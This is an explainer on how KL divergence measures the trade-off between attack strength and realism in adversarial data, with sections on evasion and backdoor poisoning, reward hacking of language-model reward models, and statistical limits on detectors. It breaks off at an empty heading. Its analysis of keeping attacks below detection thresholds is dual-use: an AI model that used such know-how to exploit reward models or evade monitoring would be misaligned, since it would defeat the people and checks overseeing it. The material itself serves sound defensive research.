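# Attack strength and realism in adversarial data: the trade-off measured by KL divergence

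## Background: attack strength, real data and KL divergence

Adversarial data are inputs designed to make a system fail. Attackers produce them to do harm, and engineers produce them to find a system's weak points before it goes into service. The difficulty for both is that the most damaging inputs tend to be unlike anything the system normally receives, which makes them easy to detect or dismiss.

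Dangerous situations are rare on real roads, so someone testing a self-driving car can use a program to generate many of them in simulation. The program controls the other vehicles and steers them towards collisions with the car under test. If it aims only for collisions, many of the results will include unrealistic driving, such as cars that leave the road to reach their target or turn harder than a real car can. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of this kind, built from recordings of ordinary traffic in US cities, with three settings for how aggressively one vehicle pursues the tested car. From the mildest setting to the harshest, the collision rate between the two rose from 18.9% to 47.8%, and the impact speed rose from 4.2 to 7.8 metres per second. The pursuing vehicle also left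 the road about twice as often, and the simulated accelerations differed more from the recorded ones.

The tester in this example is an adversary in the technical sense, whose goal is to cause collisions. Attack strength is how far the data advance that goal. In other settings, it might be the error that an attack adds to a sensor's estimate, or the reward that a victim loses. Attack strength depends on the victim as well as the data, since traffic that causes collisions for one driving program may be harmless to another.

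The real distribution, P, gives the probability of each traffic situation the car might meet when nobody is attacking it. The attack distribution, Q, gives the probability of each situation the generator produces. Realism is the closeness of Q to P under some stated measure. A generator that copied P would be perfectly realistic but nearly useless for attacking the car. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) points out that models that imitate recorded traffic learn mostly from uneventful driving, so it is hard to make them produce dangerous situations. It also explains that vehicles given collision as their objective may move unnaturally, because real road users are not trying to hit anyone.

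Nobody knows P exactly, but researchers have samples from it, such as the 500-odd hours of recorded driving in the dataset that Phoolari and colleagues used. Reproducing P is hard even without an adversary. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, call the realism of other road users' behaviour a fundamental challenge for traffic simulators, because popular simulators move the surrounding vehicles by simple rules or replay recordings.

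### Three kinds of adversarial data

An adversary can alter an existing input, make a new one from scratch, or corrupt the data from which a system learns.

Altered inputs have received the most study. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classifies them as evasion attacks in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Attackers usually create them by optimisation. They start from a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly, then search for the change that most increases the classifier's error, within a limit on the size of the change. Researchers have also done this physically, with black and white stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition. Criminals often skip the optimisation. NIST describes a study of 4,600 images that a commercial phishing detector was uncertain about. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, made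 with simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring.

An attacker can make an adversarial input from scratch instead of altering an existing one. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difference with a stop sign. One attacker puts stickers on an existing sign, while another manufactures a new sign, perhaps smaller or in a different font, that people still recognize as a stop sign but a classifier does not. To make images from scratch, Song and colleagues trained a generative model, which turns random numbers into pictures of a requested class. They then searched for random numbers that produced pictures the target classifier got wrong, and paid crowd workers to check that each picture still showed the requested class.

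This worked well against defences that came with mathematical guarantees. One defence guaranteed that changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, could fool the classifier on at most 5.8% of a standard set of handwritten digits. Song and colleagues generated digits from scratch, and 88.8% of them fooled the same classifier. The guarantee still held, because it covered only small changes to known images, and the new digits did not have to be close to any known image. Researchers call such inputs "unrestricted", but they also use the word for heavy edits to existing images, such as recolouring. Generated traffic falls somewhere between altering an existing input and generating one from scratch, since Phoolari and colleagues start from one second of recorded driving and generate what follows.

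Poisoning attacks happen earlier, when the attacker inserts or modifies records in the training set and the system learns the fault from them. In a 2008 attack on spam filters, researchers wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, and filters that learned from it began to block legitimate email. In a backdoor attack, which is more selective, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label, and the trained classifier later assigns that label to any image with the patch. For poisoning, P is the distribution of ordinary training records and Q is the distribution of the planted ones. Detection means finding the planted records before training. NIST notes that methods for cleaning a training set catch backdoor poisoning better when poisoned records make up a large share of the data and worse when the attack is stealthy. It calls this a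 trade-off between attack success and detectability.

### Why attackers and testers both want realism

Attackers want realism to avoid detection. The phishing detector in NIST's example sent uncertain cases to human analysts, so a page that looked odd enough to raise doubts got a second, better examination. How much realism an attacker needs depends on how closely anyone is checking, and the known cases may be a poor guide to how much is needed. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face verification with masks, deepfakes, and pictures or videos of other people. That count leaves out any attempts that looked real enough to escape detection.

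Testers need realistic scenarios because they have to act on the results, even though they have no detector to evade. If the tested car crashes because another vehicle changed direction faster than tyres allow, the engineers learn very little about what to fix, and a repair might make the car worse at ordinary driving. Phoolari and colleagues therefore ask for scenarios that are "simultaneously challenging and plausible". Plausible scenarios must include rare events, because those are what the tester is looking for. A useful measure of realism should give rare events a moderate penalty and impossible events a prohibitive one, as KL divergence does.

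### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler introduced in 1951, compares two distributions outcome by outcome:

D(Q||P) = Σ Q(x) log( Q(x) / P(x) )

The KL divergence of the attack distribution Q from the real-data distribution P is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over all outcomes x, weighted by their probability under the attack, Q(x). For continuous data, the average is an integral over densities instead of a sum. The divergence is zero when Q and P are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms, and one bit is about 0.693 nats.

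A case with two outcomes is enough to see how it behaves. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard in 10% of ordinary encounters, and a generator makes it brake hard in 50%. Then

D(Q||P) = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.805 − 0.294 = 0.511 nats.

*Six and a half intuitions for KL divergence* offers several ways to interpret a KL divergence, two of which are useful here. The first is as extra surprise, where the surprise of an outcome is the negative logarithm of the probability an observer gave it. An observer who expects ordinary traffic but receives the generator's traffic is, on average, 0.511 nats more surprised per encounter than one who knew about the generator.

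KL divergence can also be read as the average evidence of an attack that each encounter gives an observer who knows both distributions. Hard braking is five times as likely under the attack as in real traffic, and gentle driving is only 0.56 times as likely. The logarithms of these ratios average 0.511 per encounter when the attack is under way, and they add up over independent encounters. After ten encounters, five of them with hard braking, the record is about 165 times as likely under the attack as in real traffic. Because KL divergence measures how fast this evidence accumulates, it sets limits on a detector's error rates.

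Swapping the two distributions gives a different number:

D(P||Q) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) = −0.161 + 0.529 = 0.368 nats.

This is the average over real data, so it measures how quickly ordinary traffic shows that the generator is not at work. Because the order matters, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For attacks the natural choice is D(Q||P), which averages over the data that a defender receives during one. (Textbooks often use P for the truth and Q for somebody's model of it, so the letters may need swapping before formulas match.)

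The difference between D(Q||P) and D(P||Q) can be infinite. If the generator makes the car ahead brake hard every time, D(Q||P) is ln 10, or 2.3 nats, but D(P||Q) is infinite because real traffic contains gentle encounters that this generator never produces. One gentle encounter is enough to show that the data didn't come from the generator. The infinity switches direction if a generator copies real traffic 99% of the time and otherwise sends a car straight through a solid wall. P gives that event zero probability, so the ratio Q(x)/P(x) has a zero in its denominator and D(Q||P) is infinite, while D(P||Q) is only 0.01 nats. Seeing a car pass through a wall once is enough to show that the data didn't come from real traffic.

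Rare events raise the divergence far less than impossible ones. If the drive through the wall is replaced with an event that happens once in a million real encounters, still at 1% of the generator's output, D(Q||P) falls from infinity to 0.08 nats. Even a generator that produced the one-in-a-million event every time would have a divergence of only 13.8 nats per encounter. However, a few hundred hours of recordings are not enough to tell whether an event has probability one in a million or zero, and the divergence depends heavily on which it is.

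### Small changes to an input, large changes to the distribution

Most research on altered images limits how much each image can change. A common limit, written ε, is on the largest change to any pixel. With ε = 4/255, a pixel with 256 brightness levels can change by at most four levels. This limit applies to the difference between one image and its original, while KL divergence compares two populations of images, so one measure can be small when the other is large.

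If a thermometer reports only whole degrees and an adversary adds 0.1 to every reading, each change is small, but D(Q||P) is infinite because the real thermometer never reports a value such as 20.1. A large change can also leave the distribution exactly as it was. Suppose each photograph in a collection shows one car, which is equally likely to be red or blue regardless of what else is in the picture. Repainting every red car blue and every blue car red changes thousands of pixels in each picture by large amounts, but the distribution stays the same. If only the red cars were repainted blue, each picture would still look fine by itself, but the collection would contain no red cars, and D(Q||P) would be ln 2, about 0.69 nats per picture.

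Statistical tests can often detect pixel-level attacks on real classifiers from a small batch of images. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that 50 altered images were enough for a test to tell them from legitimate ones for most datasets and models, although the test failed for attacks on decision trees that classify handwritten digits. In *USAD* (2026), Zhou, Tian and colleagues detected batches of just ten altered images almost every time at ε = 4/255. They attribute this partly to the attack pushing images off the region that clean images occupy, which changes how widely the classifier's internal features spread even if their average hardly moves. A person might notice nothing in the same ten images. The test also reacts to harmless changes in the distribution that affect these features, so a detection does not prove that there was an attack.

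There is also a general reason to expect a large shift. *DDAD* (Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an attack leaves the true label unchanged, a classifier's error rate on attacked inputs is at most its error rate on clean inputs plus the L1 distance between the distributions of clean and attacked inputs. The L1 distance is twice the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. Total variation alone is enough for the bound, because "the classifier gets this input wrong" is a single event. So if an attack raises the error rate from 5% to 95%, the total variation distance between clean and attacked images must be at least 0.9 out of a possible 1, however little each pixel moved. This does not give the defender a detector, because the event that separates the two distributions is misclassification,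 and a defender who could recognise misclassified images would not need to detect attacks.

Some attackers aim for something like the colour swap, a large change that leaves the distribution alone, by editing an image's content, for example its colours or textures. *Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) argues that pixel-level changes are often perceptible because they shift the distribution away from clean images, and that subtle changes of content look more natural. But when Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) tested six content-editing attacks in *SCOOTER*, a study with 346 participants, none produced images that passed as unmodified. Three of the attacks changed colours and three used diffusion models, a type of image generator.

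Fazlija and colleagues judged the edited pictures against ImageNet, the collection the originals came from, which is the right comparison if realism means closeness to P. ImageNet is a large set of older photographs with low resolution and uneven lighting. An edited picture that keeps those flaws fits the collection, but a crisp, well-lit one may stand out.

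## Why a stronger attack moves further from real data

An attacker who wants both damage and realism has to give up some of one to get more of the other. To work out the terms, give each possible input x a number L(x), the attacker's gain from sending it. L might be 1 when a classifier gets x wrong and 0 when it gets x right, or it might be the speed at which two cars collide. Attack strength is the average gain over the attack distribution, written E_Q[L]. Now charge the attacker a price λ for each nat of divergence. The best attack is the distribution Q that maximises

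E_Q[L] − λ·D(Q||P).

A high price describes a cautious attacker, and a low price describes one who hardly minds standing out.

Much of the mathematics comes from distributionally robust optimisation, which studies decisions that hold up even if the estimated probabilities are somewhat wrong. To test a decision, a planner looks for the worst distribution near the estimated one, which is the same problem the attacker solves. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a review of the field, describes work in control theory with a "fictitious adversary" who may change the noise in a system in any way but incurs a penalty equal to the KL divergence. People who fine-tune language models also solve this problem, with L as a score for good answers and P as the original model's output. They have measured how close real optimisers come to the theoretical best.

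### The best attack reweights real data

Hu and Hong (2013), in *Kullback-Leibler Divergence Constrained Distributionally Robust Optimization*, find the best Q by asking what happens when it changes slightly. Let R(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the factor by which the attack over-represents x. Moving a little probability onto x adds L(x) to the gain and log R(x) + 1 to the divergence, per unit of probability moved. The net benefit is therefore

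L(x) − λ(log R(x) + 1).

At the best attack this must be the same for every x, because otherwise the attacker could do better by moving probability from an input with a low net benefit to one with a high net benefit. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for R(x) makes R(x) proportional to exp(L(x)/λ). The probabilities must also add up to 1, so

Q*(x) = P(x)·exp(L(x)/λ) / Z, where Z = E_P[exp(L/λ)].

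This is exponential tilting. Suppose 90% of real traffic encounters are harmless, 9% are near misses and 1% are crashes, with gains of 0, 1 and 2. At λ = 1, the tilt multiplies the weight of near misses by 2.7 and of crashes by 7.4, and after rescaling the mix is 74% harmless, 20% near misses and 6% crashes. At λ = 1/3, the multipliers are 20 and 403, and the mix becomes 13%, 27% and 60%. The average gain rises from 0.11 in real traffic to 0.32 at λ = 1 and 1.46 at λ = 1/3, while the divergence from real traffic rises from zero to 0.12 and then 2.49 nats.

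Two inputs with the same gain keep their relative probabilities, so a common kind of crash stays more common than a rare one with the same gain. An impossible input stays impossible, since any multiple of zero is zero. *Contextual Distributionally Robust Optimization with Causal and Continuous Structure* (2026) notes that when P is a finite set of records, the worst case changes the weights of the records but adds no new ones. A tester who tilts a library of a thousand recorded drives gets the same drives in different proportions.

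The condition on small changes doesn't by itself prove that Q* beats every other distribution. A short calculation, which Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for language models, does. By the definition of Q*, L(x) = λ log(Q*(x)/P(x)) + λ log Z. Substituting this into the attacker's objective gives, for any Q at all,

E_Q[L] − λ·D(Q||P) = λ log Z − λ·D(Q||Q*).

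Only the last term depends on Q. It is zero when Q = Q* and lowers the total otherwise, so Q* is the unique best attack and λ log Z is the best achievable value. (Dividing by λ gives the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which says that log E_P[exp(f)] is the maximum over Q of E_Q[f] − D(Q||P), here with f = L/λ.)

The same line shows that an attack whose objective is δ below the best is within δ/λ nats of Q*. Good attacks therefore have similar distributions, even if different methods produced them. Csiszár and Breuer (2015), in *Almost Worst Case Distributions in Multiple Priors Models*, prove a similar clustering result for a much wider family of divergences.

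### The strength–divergence frontier

Lowering the price λ step by step produces a series of best attacks, each stronger and less realistic than the one before. Together they trace the strength–divergence frontier. It is easier to follow in terms of t = 1/λ, which measures how hard the attacker tilts, and the function

K(t) = log E_P[exp(tL)].

Differentiating K gives the average gain under the tilted distribution, so the attack strength is K′(t). The logarithm of Q*(x)/P(x) is tL(x) − K(t), and averaging that over the attack gives the divergence:

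D = t·K′(t) − K(t).

*Robust Sensitivity Analysis for Stochastic Systems* (Lam, 2013) uses these two formulas to study how much error a wrong model can cause in a simulation. When t increases slightly, the gain rises at the rate K″(t), which is the variance of L under the attack. This variance is positive unless every input brings the same gain. The divergence rises at the rate t·K″(t). Dividing the second rate by the first shows that each further unit of gain adds t nats of divergence, an amount that increases along the frontier because t does.

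An attacker may have a fixed limit on divergence instead of a penalty for it, or a damage target to reach with as little divergence as possible. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) shows that, in ordinary cases, the distribution with the most gain for a given divergence also has the least divergence for that gain, so both problems have the same solution, a tilted distribution.

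A tester can estimate the frontier before building any attack, because K and its derivative are averages over real data. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues did this for language models in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), using only the original model's outputs and their scores. They also found that the improvement over real data is exactly λ times the sum of D(Q||P) and D(P||Q). The estimate of the frontier gets worse as t grows, because the exponential gives nearly all the weight to the few highest-scoring samples.

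### Small attacks are cheap

Near t = 0 the formulas simplify. The gain exceeds its ordinary average by about t·Var(L), where the variance is over real data, and the divergence is about t²·Var(L)/2. Eliminating t gives

extra gain ≈ √(2·Var(L)·D).

For small budgets, the extra gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Halving the extra gain cuts the divergence to a quarter, so a slight attack adds almost no divergence. The first inputs an attacker adds also produce far more gain per nat than later ones. The variance matters because an attacker who can only reweight real data needs some inputs to be more damaging than others.

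Lam also calculates the next term, which is D/3 times the third cumulant of the gain (a measure of its lopsidedness) divided by the gain's variance. This term is positive when large gains are rare, as they usually are for attackers, so the square-root law then understates what an attacker can gain with a small budget. *Worst-case sensitivity* (2020) derives the same square-root growth for other smooth divergences.

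For larger budgets, the square-root law can become an upper limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that the extra gain never exceeds √(2σ²D) if the gain has sub-Gaussian tails, meaning that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with variance σ². This σ² can be much larger than the gain's actual variance, so the limit may be loose. When the gain is normally distributed, as in the sensor attacks worked out later, the law is exact at every budget.

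An attacker can cause more errors with the same total divergence by spreading the attack over many inputs. Divergence adds up over independent inputs, so an attacker with a total budget of B nats can use B/T on each of T inputs. The total gain is then about √(2·Var(L)·B·T), which keeps growing with T. For example, if a classifier gets 1% of real inputs wrong, an attacker with a budget of one nat can cause 1.7 extra errors on average over 100 inputs, and about 14 over 10,000. Those 14 would be hard to notice among the hundred or so errors the classifier makes anyway. However, an attacker who needs one particular error at one particular moment can't use this method.

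### An example with a 1% error rate

The same classifier shows what the whole frontier looks like. Count an error as a gain of 1 and a correct answer as 0, so attack strength is simply the error rate. To raise it from 1% to q, the attacker must spend at least

D = q·ln(q/0.01) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/0.99).

| Error rate under attack | Least divergence, nats per input | Slope, nats per further percentage point |
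|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.14 | 0.024 |
| 50% | 1.61 | 0.046 |
| 90% | 3.82 | 0.068 |
| 100% | 4.61 | none left to gain |

The attacker reaches these figures by selecting from real inputs. For a 10% error rate, the attacker keeps every input the classifier gets wrong and one in 11 of those it gets right. For 50%, the attacker keeps only one in 99 of the inputs it gets right, and for 100%, none of them. The inputs the classifier gets wrong stay in their natural proportions to one another, and so do any remaining inputs it gets right. Changing those proportions would add divergence without adding errors, so no attack can reach the same error rate with a lower divergence than the one in the table.

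Raising the error rate from 1% to 2% requires a KL divergence of 0.004 nats, and raising it from 1% to 10% requires 0.14. Going from 50% to 100% adds 2.99 nats, nearly twice the divergence needed to go from 1% to 50%. At 0.14 nats, the true increase is 9 points, while the square-root law predicts only 5.3 and Lam's correction raises the prediction to about 10.

The last row is ln 100, the negative logarithm of the original error rate. Hu and Hong prove the general result that a KL divergence of ln(1/v) is enough to make an event of probability v certain. Improving the classifier therefore increases the required divergence only slowly. If it made one tenth as many errors on real data, an attacker who wanted a 100% error rate would need 6.91 nats per input instead of 4.61, though the attacker would also have to find inputs that are ten times rarer.

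### Where the curve is flat and where it breaks down

The curve is flat beyond 4.61 nats in this example because the error rate can't go above 100%. Moving further from real data than that makes the attack less realistic without raising the error rate. Breuer and Csiszár show that the curve stops rising at −log P(maximum gain) whenever real data reach the maximum gain with positive probability. If real data can come arbitrarily close to the maximum but never reach it, the curve keeps rising by smaller and smaller amounts. If every real input brings the same gain, the curve is flat from the start, because reweighting the inputs can't change the average.

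The derivation assumes that the attacker can choose any distribution and knows P and L, and that the victim doesn't change in response. It also assumes that the gain depends only on the data that P describes. Attacks that depend on anything else, such as a hidden true state, can be strong at zero divergence, and are covered in a later section.

The most delicate assumption is that K(t) is finite for some positive t, which requires the probability of a large gain to fall off at least exponentially. This always holds when the gain has an upper limit, but it might not hold for a financial loss. Hu and Hong, like Breuer and Csiszár, show that if it fails, an attacker can get unlimited average gain from any positive budget, so the trade-off disappears.

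*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how an attacker can raise the average gain with very little KL divergence when gains have a heavy tail. The attacker leaves nearly all the data unchanged and occasionally sends something with an enormous gain. Suppose the probability of a gain above x is 1/x². Sending data with gains above 1,000 in 1% of cases adds more than ten to the average gain and produces a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Sending data with gains above a million in one case per 100,000 also adds more than ten, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. With a light tail this fails, because the probability of an extreme gain shrinks so fast that its logarithm cancels the reduction in divergence from sending such data less often.

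In an intermediate case, K(t) and its slope are finite up to some largest t, and K(t) is infinite beyond it. Breuer and Csiszár show that the frontier then becomes a straight line, so each further unit of gain requires the same increase in KL divergence. Along this line, no distribution attains the best value, but attacks can come arbitrarily close to it.

### Why actual attacks cost more than the minimum

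Selection is the simplest way to stay near the frontier. In best-of-N sampling, the attacker draws N real inputs and sends the one with the highest gain. With the 1% classifier, 69 draws are enough to include an error half the time. If the attacker breaks ties at random, the result lies exactly on the frontier, at 1.61 nats, because the selection doesn't favour any one error over another. Mroueh proves that, under mild conditions, the divergence of best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N for any gain function. For 69 draws, this bound is 3.25 nats. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) analyses a variant with a random number of draws, after rescaling the gain so that it is uniform between 0 and 1. The variant's divergence is within 0.007 nats of the minimum for the same average gain.

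Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the theoretical frontier on both safety and summarisation tasks, while three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, fell well short. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) had already found that reinforcement learning raises the score less per nat of divergence than best-of-N does. These experiments rewarded good answers rather than harmful ones, but there is no obvious reason why the training methods would use divergence more efficiently when the score rewards harm.

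Finding a one-in-a-million failure by selection takes about a million draws, so most attackers search for damaging inputs directly. In doing so, they tend to move further from real data than the gain in attack strength requires.

One reason is that an attack can repeat the same input. Suppose the 1% of inputs that the classifier gets wrong consists of 10,000 different pictures, all equally likely. An attack that sends all of them in equal proportions has a KL divergence of 4.61 nats from the real data. An attack that sends only one of them causes just as many errors, but its divergence is 13.8 nats because that picture makes up only one in a million real inputs. An optimiser that measures only the error rate scores the two attacks equally.

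Adding a KL penalty, as later sections describe for training, should fix this if the generator can produce the ideal reweighting exactly. Dymetman argues that real generators can't, so the penalty often fails. In one of his examples, three of five possible outputs count as successes, with a combined initial probability of 50%. One candidate succeeds 93% of the time and keeps the successes in roughly their original proportions, with a KL divergence of 0.44 nats from the original distribution. Another succeeds 98% of the time but produces a single output in 88% of cases, and its divergence is 1.22 nats, about twice the minimum for that success rate. If those are the only options, the optimiser switches to the repetitive one once the penalty's weight, λ, falls below about 0.064, so reducing the penalty can mean gaining a few more successes but losing most of the variety.

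Gradient search also adds more divergence than the gain requires, but for a different reason. The gradient of L shows which change to an input would increase the gain, but not whether real data ever look like the result. Often they don't, which fits Zhou and colleagues' explanation of why altered images are easy to detect in batches. The divergence may then be infinite in the strict mathematical sense.

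Kwa and colleagues measured this for text. They used a gradient-based search to find strings of tokens that a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers, would rate highly. The best string had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot. If the chatbot were changed to give this string 1% of the time, the KL divergence from the original would be 13.35 nats, and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. For the same divergence, the chatbot could keep only the top one in 600,000 of its own answers. This was one search method against one reward model, and a better search might find strings with much higher scores, but it would be hard for a higher score to make up for such a low probability.

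Attackers also misestimate L. They seldom have unlimited access to the victim, so many optimise against a substitute model. Tilting amplifies the substitute's errors. If the substitute overestimates the gain from some input by 1, the tilt multiplies that input's weight by an extra exp(1/λ), which is 2.7 at λ = 1 but 148 at λ = 0.2. As λ falls, more of the attack consists of inputs that fool only the substitute, and these add divergence without doing harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the shortfall grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ. Averaging several substitutes reduces it if their errors are independent, but not if they all make the same mistakes.

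Some testers try to reach rare failures without leaving the frontier. In *Generating Plausible Stress Scenarios via Large Deviations*, Deo (2026) tries to do this for financial stress tests, where regulators want severe but plausible scenarios and have few or no examples of a real crisis. He targets the real distribution restricted to cases in which the loss exceeds a threshold, the equivalent of the 100% row in the table. As the threshold rises, these cases concentrate around the combinations of causes most likely to produce a large loss. Deo's method makes observed data more extreme while preserving those combinations. In two simulated financial networks, it reproduced the distribution of large losses, including in settings where the generators he compared it with produced no large losses. The method assumes that the pattern in the observed data continues at greater extremes, and a new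 kind of crisis could break that pattern.

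## How divergence limits what any detector can do

Divergence matters to an attacker because a detector can use it. Suppose a detector has to classify some data, either one input or a long series of them, as real or attacked. A false alarm is flagging real data as an attack, and a miss is passing an attack as real data. Either error is easy to avoid alone, since a detector that flags everything never misses. A detector that ignores the data and flags at random 30% of the time has a false-alarm probability of 30% and a miss probability of 70%. These probabilities add up to 1 for any detector that ignores the data, so a sum of 1 means the detector is useless, while a perfect detector has a sum of 0.

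The limits below apply even when a detector's designer knows the real distribution P and the attack distribution Q exactly. In practice, designers have to estimate P and guess Q, so their detectors usually do worse.

### The likelihood ratio test

The likelihood ratio test flags data x when they are more than c times as likely under the attack as in ordinary operation, that is, when Q(x)/P(x) > c. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test with the same or a lower false-alarm probability has a lower miss probability.

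*Hypothesis Testing* (Mao, 2022) gives a short proof. Flagging x adds P(x) to the false-alarm probability and subtracts Q(x) from the miss probability. A detector with a fixed allowance of false alarms should therefore flag the inputs with the highest Q(x)/P(x), down to some cutoff c, because they remove the most misses per unit of false alarm. Any other way of using the same allowance replaces some inputs with ratios above c with others below c, which lets more attacks through. If many inputs have a ratio of exactly c, the test flags a random share of them to use up the allowance.

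The traffic generator described earlier makes the car ahead brake hard in 50% of encounters instead of 10%. The likelihood ratio of a record depends only on how many hard brakings it contains. Over ten independent encounters, a detector that flags records with three or more hard brakings has a false-alarm probability of 7.0% and a miss probability of 5.5%. Raising the threshold to four changes these to 1.3% and 17.2%. No other analysis of the same ten outcomes can reduce the misses without adding false alarms.

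Against an exponentially tilted attack, the log-likelihood ratio is L(x)/λ minus a constant, so the best detector ranks inputs by the attacker's gain. Over many inputs, it adds up the gains and flags totals too high to attribute to chance. The previous section described an attack with a total divergence of one nat that causes about 14 extra errors over 10,000 inputs, on top of the usual 100. The usual count has a standard deviation of about 10, so even a defender who counted the errors perfectly and set the threshold halfway between 100 and 114 would have false-alarm and miss probabilities of about 24% each.

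### A floor under the two errors

If a detector flags every x in some set S, its false-alarm probability is P(S) and its miss probability is 1 − Q(S). The sum is 1 − (Q(S) − P(S)), and total variation distance (TV) is the largest value that Q(S) − P(S) can take. Therefore

false alarm + miss ≥ 1 − TV.

The likelihood ratio test with a threshold of 1 reaches this minimum. In the braking example, the threshold of three brakings reaches it with a sum of 0.125, so the total variation distance over ten encounters is 0.875.

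Total variation is hard to calculate for long records because it doesn't add up over observations. KL divergence does, if the observations are independent, and two inequalities convert it into a limit on TV:

TV ≤ √(D/2) (Pinsker)

TV ≤ √(1 − e^(−D)) (Bretagnolle–Huber)

Here D is the KL divergence between the two distributions of everything the detector sees. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, prove Pinsker's inequality by reducing the data to a single yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the detector flags them. Processing data cannot increase KL divergence, so the divergence between the probabilities of flagging under the two distributions is at most D. That divergence is also at least twice the square of the difference between the probabilities, so the difference is at most √(D/2).

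The same reduction limits each type of error separately. The previous section's table uses the two-outcome divergence for a classifier with a 1% error rate. It also applies to a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate if "the detector flags the data" replaces "the classifier makes an error". For example, with a total divergence of 1.61 nats, such a detector catches at most half of attacks.

If an attack has a divergence of 0.01 nats per observation and the observations are independent, the total divergence after n observations is 0.01n nats. *Minimax Statistical Estimation under Wasserstein Contamination* (2023) gives both bounds in this form. The last column of the table shows the true minimum for one such attack, which adds 0.14 standard deviations to every reading from a normally distributed sensor.

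| Observations | Total divergence, nats | Lowest possible sum of errors, by Pinsker | Lowest possible sum, by Bretagnolle–Huber | True minimum for the shifted sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| 200 | 2 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| 500 | 5 | 0 | 0.003 | 0.11 |

After ten observations, every detector is close to useless against this attack. Its error rates must still sum to at least 0.50 after 50 observations and at least 0.07 after 200. Pinsker's inequality gives the stronger limit up to 1.594 nats, according to *On f-Divergences* (2018). *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) notes that the inequality gives no information from 2 nats upward.

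These bounds provide guarantees only for the attacker, and the shifted sensor is much harder to detect after 200 observations than the 0.07 might suggest. Total variation (TV) is symmetric, so the bounds also hold with D(P||Q) in place of D(Q||P), and the smaller divergence gives the tighter limit. For a single braking encounter, the true TV is 0.40, and Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.51 using D(Q||P) and 0.43 using D(P||Q).

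### Which divergence governs which error

For long records, the Chernoff–Stein lemma limits how quickly one type of error can fall while the other stays below a fixed level. In the version Polyanskiy and Wu prove, the detector sees n independent observations. If it keeps its false-alarm probability below, say, 1%, its miss probability can fall roughly as e^(−n·D(P||Q)), and no faster. If it instead keeps its miss probability below a fixed level, its false-alarm probability can fall roughly as e^(−n·D(Q||P)).

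D(P||Q) controls how often a detector misses attacks, even though it is an average over real data. A detector that seldom raises false alarms has to pass nearly every record that looks typical of real data, so it misses an attack when the attack produces such a record. Typical real records are about e^(n·D(P||Q)) times less likely under the attack than in ordinary operation, so misses become rarer at that rate as n grows.

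In the braking example, D(P||Q) is 0.368 nats and D(Q||P) is 0.511. Polyanskiy and Wu suggest estimating the number of observations needed by dividing the negative logarithm of the desired error probability by the divergence. This rule of thumb gives about 38 encounters for a one-in-a-million miss probability and about 27 for a one-in-a-million false-alarm probability. It ignores smaller terms that can matter in short records.

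The difference is starker for the generator that makes the car ahead brake hard every time, for which D(P||Q) is infinite. The best detector passes only records with at least one gentle encounter, so it never misses this attack. It raises a false alarm only when real traffic produces n hard brakings in a row, which has probability 0.1^n, or e^(−2.3n), where 2.3 nats is D(Q||P).

Papers on attacks differ in which divergence they limit. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017) study attackers who replace the commands sent to a machine in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*. They call an attack ε-stealthy if, for every detector that keeps misses below a fixed level, the false-alarm probability falls no faster than e^(−εk) over k time steps. They prove that this requires the divergence of attacked measurements from normal ones, D(Q||P), to average at most ε per step in the long run.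 Limiting D(P||Q) instead restricts how fast misses can fall. The choice matters little for faint attacks, where the two divergences are nearly equal, but it matters a great deal when one of them is infinite.

The lemma also assumes that the defender knows P and Q and that neither changes. *A doubly composite Chernoff–Stein lemma and its applications* (2025) extends it to cases where each may be any member of a set of distributions, or may vary arbitrarily from one observation to the next.

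### Budgets per step and budgets in total

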